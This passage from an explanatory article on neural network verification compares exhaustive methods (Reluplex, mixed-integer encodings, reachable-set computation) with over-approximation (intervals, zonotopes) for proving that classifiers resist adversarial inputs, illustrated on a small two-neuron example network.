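# Complete and Incomplete Methods for Finding Adversarial Inputs to Neural Networks, and the False Counterexamples That Abstraction Produces

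## The question a verifier answers and what its answers mean

An adversarial input is an input to a neural network with a small, deliberate change that makes the network give a wrong answer. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to determine by mathematical proof whether any such change exists within stated limits. Some verifiers work through every case and always reach an answer if they have enough time. Others replace the network with a simpler description that includes everything the network can do, and possibly more. This makes them much faster, but the description may allow a wrong answer on an input that the real network classifies correctly. Researchers also use attacks, programs that only search for adversarial inputs and prove nothing if they find none.

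### Adversarial inputs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest change in pixel values that would make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. For every network and image they tried, they found a changed version that the network got wrong and that a person could hardly tell from the original. In one set of 64 images changed so that AlexNet, an image classifier, would misclassify them, the average distortion was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

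Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that random sampling around an image is an inefficient way to find adversarial inputs. This makes it hard to establish robustness by ordinary testing.

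Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect of such tiny changes to the way they add up across inputs. Suppose a neuron sums n inputs with weights of average size m. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If the average size of the weights is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the sum moves by about 5.9.

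The problem is still open. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a network with standard training correctly classifies 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

### The box and the margin

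Most work on verification concerns ReLU networks. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds constants, and applies an activation function to each result. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If we knew whether each ReLU's input was positive, the network would reduce to a single linear formula, which is easy to analyze. But which ReLUs have positive inputs depends on the network's input. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that the ReLUs turn a problem that ordinary linear programming could solve into an NP-hard one, for which no known method is fast in every case.

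A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) formulates the problem as an implication: if the input is in the set X, the output must be in the set Y. For local robustness, X contains every input within distance ε of a given input, and Y contains every output in which the correct class has the highest score.

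X is the perturbation set, and its shape depends on the distance measure. The usual choice is the max norm, which measures the largest change to any one input value. Each value may then move by up to ε independently of the others, so the perturbation set is a box. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this choice by arguing that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, and that a classifier should not respond to changes too small to be stored. Linear inequalities also describe the box exactly, which is a practical advantage.

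That argument only covers very small ε, though, and researchers routinely use larger values, such as the 8/255 above, on the looser ground that people still see the same picture. The box is not a very good stand-in for "changes that should not matter", because rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change many pixel values by much more than 8/255, and a proof about the box does not cover inputs outside it.

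The output condition shrinks to one number. The margin is the correct class's score minus a rival's score, and the network classifies correctly when this is positive against every rival. Bunel and colleagues show how to append layers to a network that compute the difference and, where there are several rivals, take the smallest one. What remains is a network with a single output, m(x), and the question

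is m(x) > 0 for every x in the box?

One can also state this as minimising m over the box. If the minimum is positive, the property holds by that margin. Otherwise, an input that attains the minimum is a counterexample, which for robustness means an adversarial input. Definitions differ when the minimum is exactly zero. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, count this as a violation, which is the convention here, while others count it as satisfying the property. A verifier needs only the sign of the minimum and can stop as soon as that is certain.

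A single input with a margin of zero or less refutes the property, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Confirming the property takes an argument that covers infinitely many inputs. Bunel and colleagues stress that a verifier must prove that no counterexample can exist, "and not simply that none could be found". Ordinary gradient descent, which follows the slope of m downhill, cannot supply that proof because it may stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest value of m in the box.

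### Three verdicts

A verifier returns one of three verdicts: the property holds, the property is violated (with a counterexample attached), or unknown. VNN-COMP, the yearly international competition of neural network verifiers, penalises a wrong verdict much more than it rewards a correct one. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150 points.

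The organisers have no answer key, so when tools disagree, they count a "violated" verdict as correct if and only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. The competition's specifications describe the counterexample, not the desired property, so in the result files "unsat" (no input meets the description) means that the property holds, and "sat" means that it fails.

A verdict of "unknown" gives no information about the network. It may mean that the verifier's approximation was too coarse, or just that the verifier ran out of time. *Soundness and Completeness*, an online tutorial on verification, lists "unknown means unsafe" first among the common misconceptions.

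A verifier is sound if it returns "holds" only when the property does hold. It is complete if it is sound and, given enough time, always either proves the property or returns a real counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returned "unknown" to every question would be sound but not complete.

The condition "given enough time" in that definition matters in practice, because a complete verifier that reaches its time limit returns "unknown" like any other verifier. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran five complete verifiers on ordinary processors against 2,500 robustness questions about ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, and together they settled 972. In theory, each of the five would eventually have settled the other 1,528.

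Soundness can also fail in practice. Even if the algorithm is sound on paper, the program that implements it may have bugs, and computer arithmetic introduces rounding errors. A wrong "holds" is hard to catch because the verifier has missed the input that would expose it. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with test problems that contain planted counterexamples which strong attacks fail to find. If a verifier returns "holds" on one of these problems, the planted counterexample proves that the verifier is faulty.

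### What each approach can establish

The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes soundness in terms of the errors used in statistical testing. A sound verifier misses no violations, but it may raise false alarms. The table applies this to the main approaches, assuming exact arithmetic and bug-free programs.

| Approach | Verdicts it can establish | When it falls short | Possible error |
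|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | "Holds", or "violated" with a real counterexample | It runs out of time | None, if it finishes |
| Over-approximation alone | "Holds" | The simpler description contains a violation | A false alarm, if someone takes that violation for a real one |
| Attack | "Violated" with a real counterexample | The search finds nothing | A missed counterexample, if someone takes the failed search for a proof |

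The false alarm in the middle row is called a spurious counterexample, an input that violates the property in the simpler description but not in the real network. Liu and colleagues allow for solvers that return "violated" because of a spurious counterexample even though the property holds, and they class these solvers as sound but incomplete. Li and colleagues use a more careful design, which runs the candidate input through the real network before reporting anything. A false alarm then doesn't produce a wrong verdict, but it leaves the original question unanswered, because other inputs in the box might still violate the property.

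No such quick check exists for a failed attack, and this affects published robustness figures. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no adversarial input exists in the perturbation set. Since nobody can try every point in that set, researchers run a collection of strong attacks and count an image as robust if all of them fail. Salvatore and colleagues state explicitly that the resulting figure is an upper bound on the true one, which a stronger attack could lower. The share of images for which a sound verifier returns "holds" is a lower bound.

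### When "sound" and "complete" trade places

Different papers can appear to swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete". Das, Mohalik and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, present a program that samples inputs in search of a violation. They call it "sound but not complete", meaning that every counterexample it returns is real and that a failed search guarantees nothing. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call the same sort of program complete but not sound. They assume that it returns "true" whenever it finds no adversarial input. A true property has no violations to find, so the program confirms every true property, which is their definition of completeness. It also confirms some false properties, so it is unsound.

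Das and colleagues apply "sound" and "complete" to finding bugs, while Szász and colleagues apply them to proving that there are none, so both usages are correct. Yannis Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, writes in his lecture slides that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". If every verdict other than "holds" counts as an alarm, a sound verifier raises an alarm for every faulty network, because it never returns "holds" for one. It also raises alarms for some correct networks.

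The ambiguity predates neural network verification and occurs throughout program analysis. Correnson and Steinhöfel (2023), in *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder*, avoid it by adding prefixes to the terms. A tool is T-sound (T for testing) if every bug it reports is real, and T-complete if it eventually reports a bug whenever one exists. P-soundness and P-completeness are the corresponding terms for proofs. People who verify neural networks have not widely adopted these prefixes.

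Even authors who agree that "sound" and "complete" concern verification define them differently. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines soundness as requiring both valid proofs and genuine counterexamples. Liu and colleagues make genuine counterexamples a requirement of completeness instead, and they list termination as a separate property. Bunel and colleagues use "unsound" only for attacks, which can disprove properties but not prove them. With an unfamiliar paper, it is safest to ignore the labels and check what its tool guarantees when it returns "holds" and when it returns "violated". From here on, "sound" and "complete" refer to proofs, as defined above.

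### A small network to work with

Real networks are far too large to follow by hand, so it helps to have one that is not. Bunel and colleagues explain their methods on a network with two inputs and two ReLUs, and the following example is of the same size. The inputs x1 and x2 each range over [-1, 1]. This is the box around the point (0, 0) with ε = 1. The two hidden neurons are

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
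h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

and the margin is

m = c − h1 − h2.

One can think of it as a classifier that gives the correct class a fixed score c and the only other class the score h1 + h2. Unless stated otherwise, c = 2.5.

At the centre of the box both neurons output zero and the margin is 2.5. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.25 the neurons output 0.75 and 0.25, and the margin is 1.5. These two points are not enough to show whether the margin is positive everywhere in the box. Lowering the constant c reduces the margin by the same amount at every point, so a low enough c makes the property false without changing the neurons.

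## The case for exhaustive search

Trying a million more points on the small network would still not prove that its margin is positive everywhere in the box, which is why some researchers favor exhaustive search. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, argue that attacks can never exhaust the inputs because they try one at a time, whereas a verifier can divide the problem into finitely many sub-problems and finish them all. If the verifier finishes without finding a violation, none exists, and any violation it does find is a real counterexample.

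Failed searches have misled people before. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that several published defences against adversarial inputs looked successful until someone devised a better attack. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe earlier work to certify an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which included 1.5 million simulated encounters. They consider this many simulations insufficient to prove that a neural network doing the same job has no faulty behaviour.

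A verifier needs a finite list of cases to check. It can list inputs, after reducing them to a grid, or activation patterns. An activation pattern specifies whether each ReLU in the network is active (passes its input on) or inactive (outputs zero).

### Going through the inputs

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) describes a search over a grid of points reached by manipulations, which are small fixed changes to an image or to the values in a hidden layer, such as raising one value by a set step. Starting from the original image, the search tries every allowed manipulation at every point it reaches, until it leaves the region under study. If the class never changes, the network is safe with respect to those manipulations.

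This extends to the points between the grid points only if the rectangles spanned by the steps also cover the whole region together and the manipulations are minimal. A manipulation is minimal if its step cannot be split into two smaller ones that meet at a point whose class differs from the class at both ends. Any change of class within a step then shows up at one of its ends. Huang and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a finite search settles the question for the continuous region.

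Checking that a manipulation is minimal requires knowing how the network behaves between the grid points, which is what the search was meant to establish. Huang and colleagues concede that computing minimal manipulations is impractical, but they reply that digital images are discrete. If the step is one unit of an 8-bit pixel value, no stored image lies between neighbouring grid points.

For continuous inputs, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) cites later work that guarantees minimality using a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the network's output can change. The small network has such a limit, because if neither input moves by more than d, each ReLU's input changes by at most 2d and the margin by at most 4d. Setting x1 and x2 each to −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 or 0.8 gives a grid of 25 points. Every point in the box is within 0.2 of a grid point in both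 inputs, so the margin there is at most 0.8 lower than at that grid point. The lowest margin on the grid is 0.9, so 25 runs of the network are enough to prove that the margin is positive throughout the box.

Huang and colleagues also carry the search from layer to layer. When it finds nothing in one layer, they map the region into the next and choose steps fine enough to reproduce the earlier ones. Their example is a network that classifies points as above or below a curve. They first searched a box extending 1 in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11), with a step of 1, which gives nine grid points. The network assigned all nine to the same class, although the box contains points of the other class. A second search, over two of the 20 neurons in the first hidden layer, found the change of class.

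In this example, the deeper search corrected a false "safe", but if it had also found nothing, only minimality could have ruled out a change of class between its grid points. Katz and colleagues object that a proof of this kind holds only if the finite set correctly represents the infinite one, and Tjeng and colleagues classify the method as incomplete.

Even where a pixel grid is fine enough, it has far too many points to check one by one. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With ε = 8/255, each can take up to 17 settings (eight steps up, eight steps down, or no change), which makes up to 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780. A trillion runs of the network would cover every combination of only nine of those values. With ε = 1/255, there can still be more than 10^1465 images.

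Huang and colleagues deal with this by searching far less of the space. For handwritten digits, they changed at most 150 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer. Even three settings per value would give about 4 × 10^71 combinations, so they also assume that an image's features are independent and that the search can vary them separately. With these restrictions, the method finds adversarial inputs well, even in an image classifier with 138 million parameters, where it altered an image of a street sign so that the network labelled it "bird house". However, its "safe" verdicts are reliable only to the extent that the assumptions hold.

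### Going through the activation patterns

An exhaustive search can go through activation patterns instead of grid points. Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the margin is a linear function of the input, and the inputs that produce the pattern form a region with flat sides. Linear programming can then find the exact minimum of the margin on that region. The small network has two ReLUs, so there are four patterns to check.

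| Active neurons | Part of the box | h1 + h2 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 2·x1 | 2 |
| Only h1 | x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| Only h2 | −x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| Neither | −x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 0 | 0 |

Every point in the box falls under at least one row, so h1 + h2 never exceeds 2. With c = 2.5, the margin is at least 0.5, so the property holds. With c = 1.5, the minimum margin is −0.5, and the point (1, 0), where both neurons output 1, is a real counterexample.

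A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n activation patterns. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10^90, so listing them all is no more feasible than listing every combination of pixel values. With activation patterns, however, a solver can often rule out enormous numbers at once, and three families of exact methods do this in different ways.

### Reluplex

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs the values one by one until all of them are within their limits, or until it can show that no repair is possible. It cannot handle a ReLU because a ReLU is not linear. Katz and colleagues therefore represent each ReLU by two variables, b for its input and f for its output, which the algorithm may at first treat as unrelated. The trial values can temporarily violate f = ReLU(b), and Reluplex repairs these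 violations along with the others.

In the small network with c = 1.5, a counterexample must have h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5. Let s = f1 + f2, b1 = x1 + x2 and b2 = x1 − x2. The search starts with every variable at zero, and one possible run goes as follows.

| Step | x1 | x2 | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | s | Next thing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | s is below 1.5 |
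| Raise f1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | f1 does not match b1 |
| Raise b1 by way of x1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x1 is above 1 |
| Lower x1 and raise x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | f2 does not match b2 |
| Raise f2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Nothing |

The values in the last row match a run of the real network. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, the margin is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so this input is a counterexample. The search found it without deciding which neurons were active.

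With c = 2.5, the search needs s ≥ 2.5, and no sequence of repairs can succeed. Katz and colleagues let the program repair the same ReLU up to a fixed number of times (they settled on five by experiment) and then split the problem into one branch where the ReLU is inactive and one where it is active. Suppose it splits on the first neuron. If h1 is inactive, s equals f2, which is at most 2. This contradicts s ≥ 2.5, so the branch is finished. If h1 is active, the program splits on the second neuron. With h2 inactive, s is x1 + x2, and with h2 active, s is 2·x1. Neither can exceed 2. The program checks three cases instead of four because the contradiction in the first branch makes it unnecessary to split on h2 there.

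On larger networks the savings are much greater. During the search, Reluplex computes tighter limits on the variables, and if a ReLU's input cannot change sign within these limits, that ReLU needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. The program also traces contradictions to their cause. If it has made eight nested assumptions and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it drops the sixth, seventh and eighth without trying their alternatives.

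They prove that the procedure is sound and complete in exact arithmetic. Their program uses floating-point numbers for speed and checks the accumulated rounding error, but they acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee soundness.

Marabou, released in 2019, is the successor to Reluplex. Zhang and colleagues count it among the tools that use branch and bound, which combines case splitting with bounds from over-approximation. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, the type usually used for images.

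### The aircraft experiment of 2017

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers were exploring a set of 45 neural networks that would take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and it scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

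The first experiment compared Reluplex with existing general-purpose solvers on eight easy questions, all of which had solutions. With four hours per question, two of the solvers solved none, two solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three. Gurobi was quick when it didn't have to split the problem into cases, but otherwise timed out. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

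The main experiment covered ten properties, some of them on many networks, for a total of 171 questions. Reluplex settled 166 and ran out of time on five. The settled questions took about ten days of computing. The property that took longest was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Proving it for 41 networks took 4.6 days. One property of a single network took 50 hours. Reluplex made about three million splits across all the settled questions, far fewer than the 2 × 10^90 patterns of a single network.

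Reluplex found violations for 36 of the questions. In 35 of these, the property was wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is far away, but the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable. In the remaining counterexample, a network disagreed with the lookup table, which confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had already shown. An exhaustive method guarantees that a counterexample is real, but people still have to judge whether it matters.

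Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness around five inputs. The time this took depended heavily on the size of the box around the input. For one input, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds when each value could move by up to 0.01, but took about four hours, more than two thousand times as long, when each value could move by up to 0.1.

These networks are still used as a benchmark. According to Ladner and colleagues, VNN-COMP 2026 included 186 questions about them, with a time limit of 116 seconds each.

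### One binary variable per undecided neuron

Tjeng and colleagues hand the problem to a mixed-integer solver, a program that optimises a linear quantity when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input z and output h, and that z always lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If u is zero or less, the output is always zero. If l is zero or more, the output always equals z. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, meaning that its computed range includes both negative and positive values, and it gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, together with four inequalities:

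h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the third inequality forces h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The four inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and a indicates whether it is active.

In the small network, the inputs of both ReLUs range from −2 to 2. For the first neuron, the last two inequalities become h1 ≤ 2·a1 and h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2·(1 − a1). The second neuron has the same two inequalities, with h2, a2 and x1 − x2 in place of h1, a1 and x1 + x2. The solver finds that the smallest value of 2.5 − h1 − h2 is 0.5. It doesn't have to try all four settings of a1 and a2, because it can temporarily let them take fractional values between 0 and 1 and use the result to rule out several settings at once.

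Stable neurons need no binary variable, so it helps to compute tight limits first. Tjeng and colleagues begin with a fast, rough method and switch to a slower, tighter one only for neurons whose sign is still undecided. They also compute the limits for the small box around each image instead of for all possible images, which reduced the average time on one classifier of handwritten digits from 58 seconds per image to 3.5.

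The number of unstable neurons predicts running time much better than network size does. The table gives per-image averages from Tjeng and colleagues for five digit classifiers at ε = 0.1.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained with proven bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
| Small convolutional, trained with proven bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial inputs | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
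| Fully connected, trained on adversarial inputs | 400 | 55 | 3.7 |
| Fully connected, trained with a different kind of proven bound | 500 | 298 | 312 |

The solver takes almost forty times as long on one of the two small convolutional networks as on the other, although they have the same architecture and differ only in their training. Of the five networks, it is slowest on the one with 500 ReLUs, where it left roughly 16% of the test images undecided after 20 minutes per image.

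The solver decided every test image for the small convolutional network trained with proven bounds, and 4.38% of the images had an adversarial input or were already misclassified. Projected gradient descent, a strong attack that repeatedly follows the slope of the network's error, had given a figure of 4.11%. For a network of the same architecture with ε = 0.4, the attack gave 39.22%, while the exact figure was 48.98%. Nearly one image in ten on this second network had looked robust only because the attack had failed, which is the best evidence in the paper for exhaustive search.

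That result comes from a favourable case, though. The largest network in the study had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of images. But the network had been trained for robustness that a verifier could prove, which lowered its accuracy so much that it misclassified 73% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images.

Mixed-integer encodings remain in use. The team behind α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, reports that for smaller networks it combines one with tight bounds from its own methods.

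### Computing every possible output

A third exact method computes the reachable set, the set of all outputs that the network can produce from inputs in the box. The method in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) starts from a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, such as the box. A linear layer turns it into another polyhedron. A layer of ReLUs cuts that polyhedron into pieces, one for each activation pattern that occurs in it, and sets the inactive coordinates of each piece to zero. The resulting polyhedra become the input to the next layer. After the last layer, the verifier checks whether any of the polyhedra overlaps the forbidden outputs.

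In the small network, the pairs (h1, h2) that can occur fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The sum h1 + h2 is 2 along the triangle's longest side and smaller everywhere else, so the minimum margin is again 0.5.

Xiang and colleagues tried the method on a random network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons each. In theory, the 49 ReLUs could produce 2^49 pieces, or about 560 trillion, but the method produced 1,250. The computation took about 21 minutes on one processor core and 12 minutes on four.

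Most of the missing pieces are empty because no input produces their activation pattern. Geometry explains part of this. Each ReLU in the first layer cuts the input space along a flat surface, and n such cuts through a space of d dimensions produce at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) pieces, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, and 50 neurons in the first layer, the limit is about 2.4 million pieces, compared with 2^50 combinations of active and inactive neurons. When a network has more inputs than neurons in the layer, the limit is the full 2^n. This helps explain why exact methods did well early on with aircraft controllers and struggled with images.

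Later tools store the pieces more efficiently. A star set describes a region as a centre plus a combination of direction vectors, with linear limits on the coefficients. Liu and colleagues explain that a linear layer changes only the centre and the vectors, and an activation pattern only adds limits, so neither step requires rebuilding the whole shape. *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool built on star sets, reports that star sets are much faster than the older representation. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes a related exact method, based on the faces of polyhedra, that outperformed Reluplex, Marabou and exact star sets on ACAS Xu.

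If a property fails, NNV's exact reachability analysis can construct the complete set of counterexamples, whereas a solver normally stops at one. To do this, the method must keep every piece of the reachable set. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes exact star sets as often infeasible for high-dimensional systems or very large networks. In VNN-COMP 2026, the NNV team started with either an approximation or the exact analysis, depending on the benchmark's complexity.

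### What NP-completeness does and doesn't imply

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network violates a property is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "yes". Here "yes" means that a violation exists, and the proof is a counterexample. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

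They translate 3-SAT into the problem to show that it is as hard as any in NP. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used the same idea to build SAT ReLU, a set of 100 test networks that Ladner and colleagues describe among the VNN-COMP benchmarks.

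Each network has one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and one hidden neuron per clause. For the clause above, the neuron can compute

ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3).

Each clause neuron is 1 for the single assignment of its three variables that breaks the clause and 0 for the other seven. The first output, y1, is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 exactly when the assignment breaks no clause.

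The verifier may choose any input between 0 and 1, however, and this opens a loophole. Setting every variable to one half makes each clause add up to 1.5, which satisfies the whole list without answering the original question. SAT ReLU closes the loophole with two more neurons per variable and a second output, y2, which must not be positive. One construction that does this is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

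Between 0 and 1, this is zero only at the two ends. If y2 is the sum of these terms, the condition y2 ≤ 0 leaves only true-or-false inputs. An input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 therefore exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. (The corresponding step in Katz and colleagues' appendix does not work as printed, because it also accepts x = 0.5. The theorem stands, since the construction above fills the gap.)

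Manino generated 50 problems with a solution and 50 without, each with between 2 and 100 variables. The correct verdicts are known in advance, so the benchmark can also reveal when a verifier gives a wrong one.

The theorem implies that no complete verifier is fast on every ReLU network unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. Better engineering can move the point at which a verifier becomes too slow but cannot remove it. When a property is false, a counterexample is always a short proof of that. But if NP differs from coNP, as is also widely conjectured, some true properties have no short proof, so even a verifier that made every choice perfectly would need a very long time to write one down.

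Even so, a typical trained network may not be hard to verify. The SAT ReLU networks encode logic puzzles in their weights, and each input varies over its full range, while a robustness question concerns a small box of inputs in which most neurons may be stable. The exponential count is an upper bound, and solvers often examine far fewer cases. Tjeng and colleagues needed 136 seconds on average for networks with 546 unstable neurons, although 2^546, the number of possible on/off combinations of those neurons, has 165 digits.

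But the theorem doesn't imply that typical networks are easy to verify, either. The five complete verifiers König tested couldn't settle most of their queries about CIFAR-10 networks, which nobody had designed to encode puzzles. Developers have some control over how hard a network is to verify, because it depends a great deal on how they train it. Tjeng and colleagues suggest adding a term to the training objective that rewards stable neurons, and they found that setting many of the weights to zero also makes verification easier.

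## The case for over-approximation

Exhaustive search can be very slow because the verification problem is NP-complete. Over-approximation checks a simpler description of the network, which is much faster, but it returns "unknown" if it cannot prove the property on that description.

The main argument for this trade is that one quick check can prove a property for infinitely many inputs. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the GPUPoly verifier can prove robustness for a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. Reluplex could take hours on a network with 300 ReLUs.

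The other argument is that "unknown" is a safe answer. An engineer who approves a network only after a sound verifier returns "holds" will never approve one that violates the property. The engineer will also fail to approve some networks that satisfy the property, but the same thing happens, after a longer wait, when an exact verifier runs out of time.

### Abstract interpretation

The theory behind over-approximation comes from abstract interpretation, a framework for analysing programs that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) credits the AI2 system with first applying the framework to deep neural networks. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) describes the system as the first sound and scalable analyser for such networks.

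An analysis of this kind needs an abstract domain, which is a family of shapes that a computer can store compactly, such as boxes. It also needs an abstract transformer for each type of layer, which is a rule that takes a shape containing every possible input to the layer and returns a shape that must contain every possible output. The returned shape may also contain points that the layer cannot produce.

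A positive lower bound on the margin proves that the perturbation set contains no adversarial input. The analysis starts with a shape that contains the whole perturbation set. If the shape after one layer contains everything the network can produce up to that point, the rule for the next layer gives a shape that does the same for that layer. The last shape therefore contains every margin the network can produce on the perturbation set. Let L be the smallest margin in that shape. Then m(x) ≥ L for every allowed input x, so if L is positive, every margin is positive.

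If L is zero or negative, there may still be no adversarial input, because the low margin may belong to one of the points that the rules added. This is how spurious counterexamples arise.

### Intervals

The simplest abstraction stores a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. In the small network, the input to each ReLU ranges from −2 to 2, so its output lies between 0 and 2. Adding the two upper limits gives h1 + h2 ≤ 4, so the margin is at least c − 4.

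Interval analysis therefore proves the property only for c above 4. The true maximum of h1 + h2 is 2, so the property is true for every c above 2, but interval analysis returns "unknown" when c is between 2 and 4.

The error comes from treating the neurons as independent. In the box, h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), but the intervals allow both values at once. Interval bounds lose precision this way even in linear layers. The difference between the two ReLU inputs is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which lies between −2 and 2, while subtracting their intervals gives −4 to 4.

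The method needs only about as much computation as running the network twice, so for n layers of N neurons each, the work grows as n·N². But the looseness in each layer's bounds carries over to the next, and in a deep network the bounds can become too loose to be useful. Müller and colleagues say that the loosest methods in general scale to bigger networks but lose too much precision to prove robustness.

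### Zonotopes

A zonotope preserves some of the dependencies between neurons that intervals lose. It describes each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, which are unknowns between −1 and 1. Neurons that depend on the same input share its symbol. In the small network, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so the ReLU inputs are e1 + e2 and e1 − e2. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2·e2, which is exact. Zonotopes lose no precision in linear layers or stable ReLUs.

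An unstable ReLU does, because its graph has a bend. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, describe a verifier called DeepZ that encloses the bend in a sloping band. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, its output becomes

h = λz + μ + μ·e, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

where e is a new noise symbol. Of all the bands that a zonotope can use here, this one has the smallest area. In the small network l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both 0.5:

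h1 = 0.5·(e1 + e2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e3

h2 = 0.5·(e1 − e2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e4

h1 + h2 = e1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4

The symbol e2 cancels, and the sum lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit improves on the intervals' 4, but the lower limit is worse than their 0 because the band includes negative values, which a ReLU cannot output.

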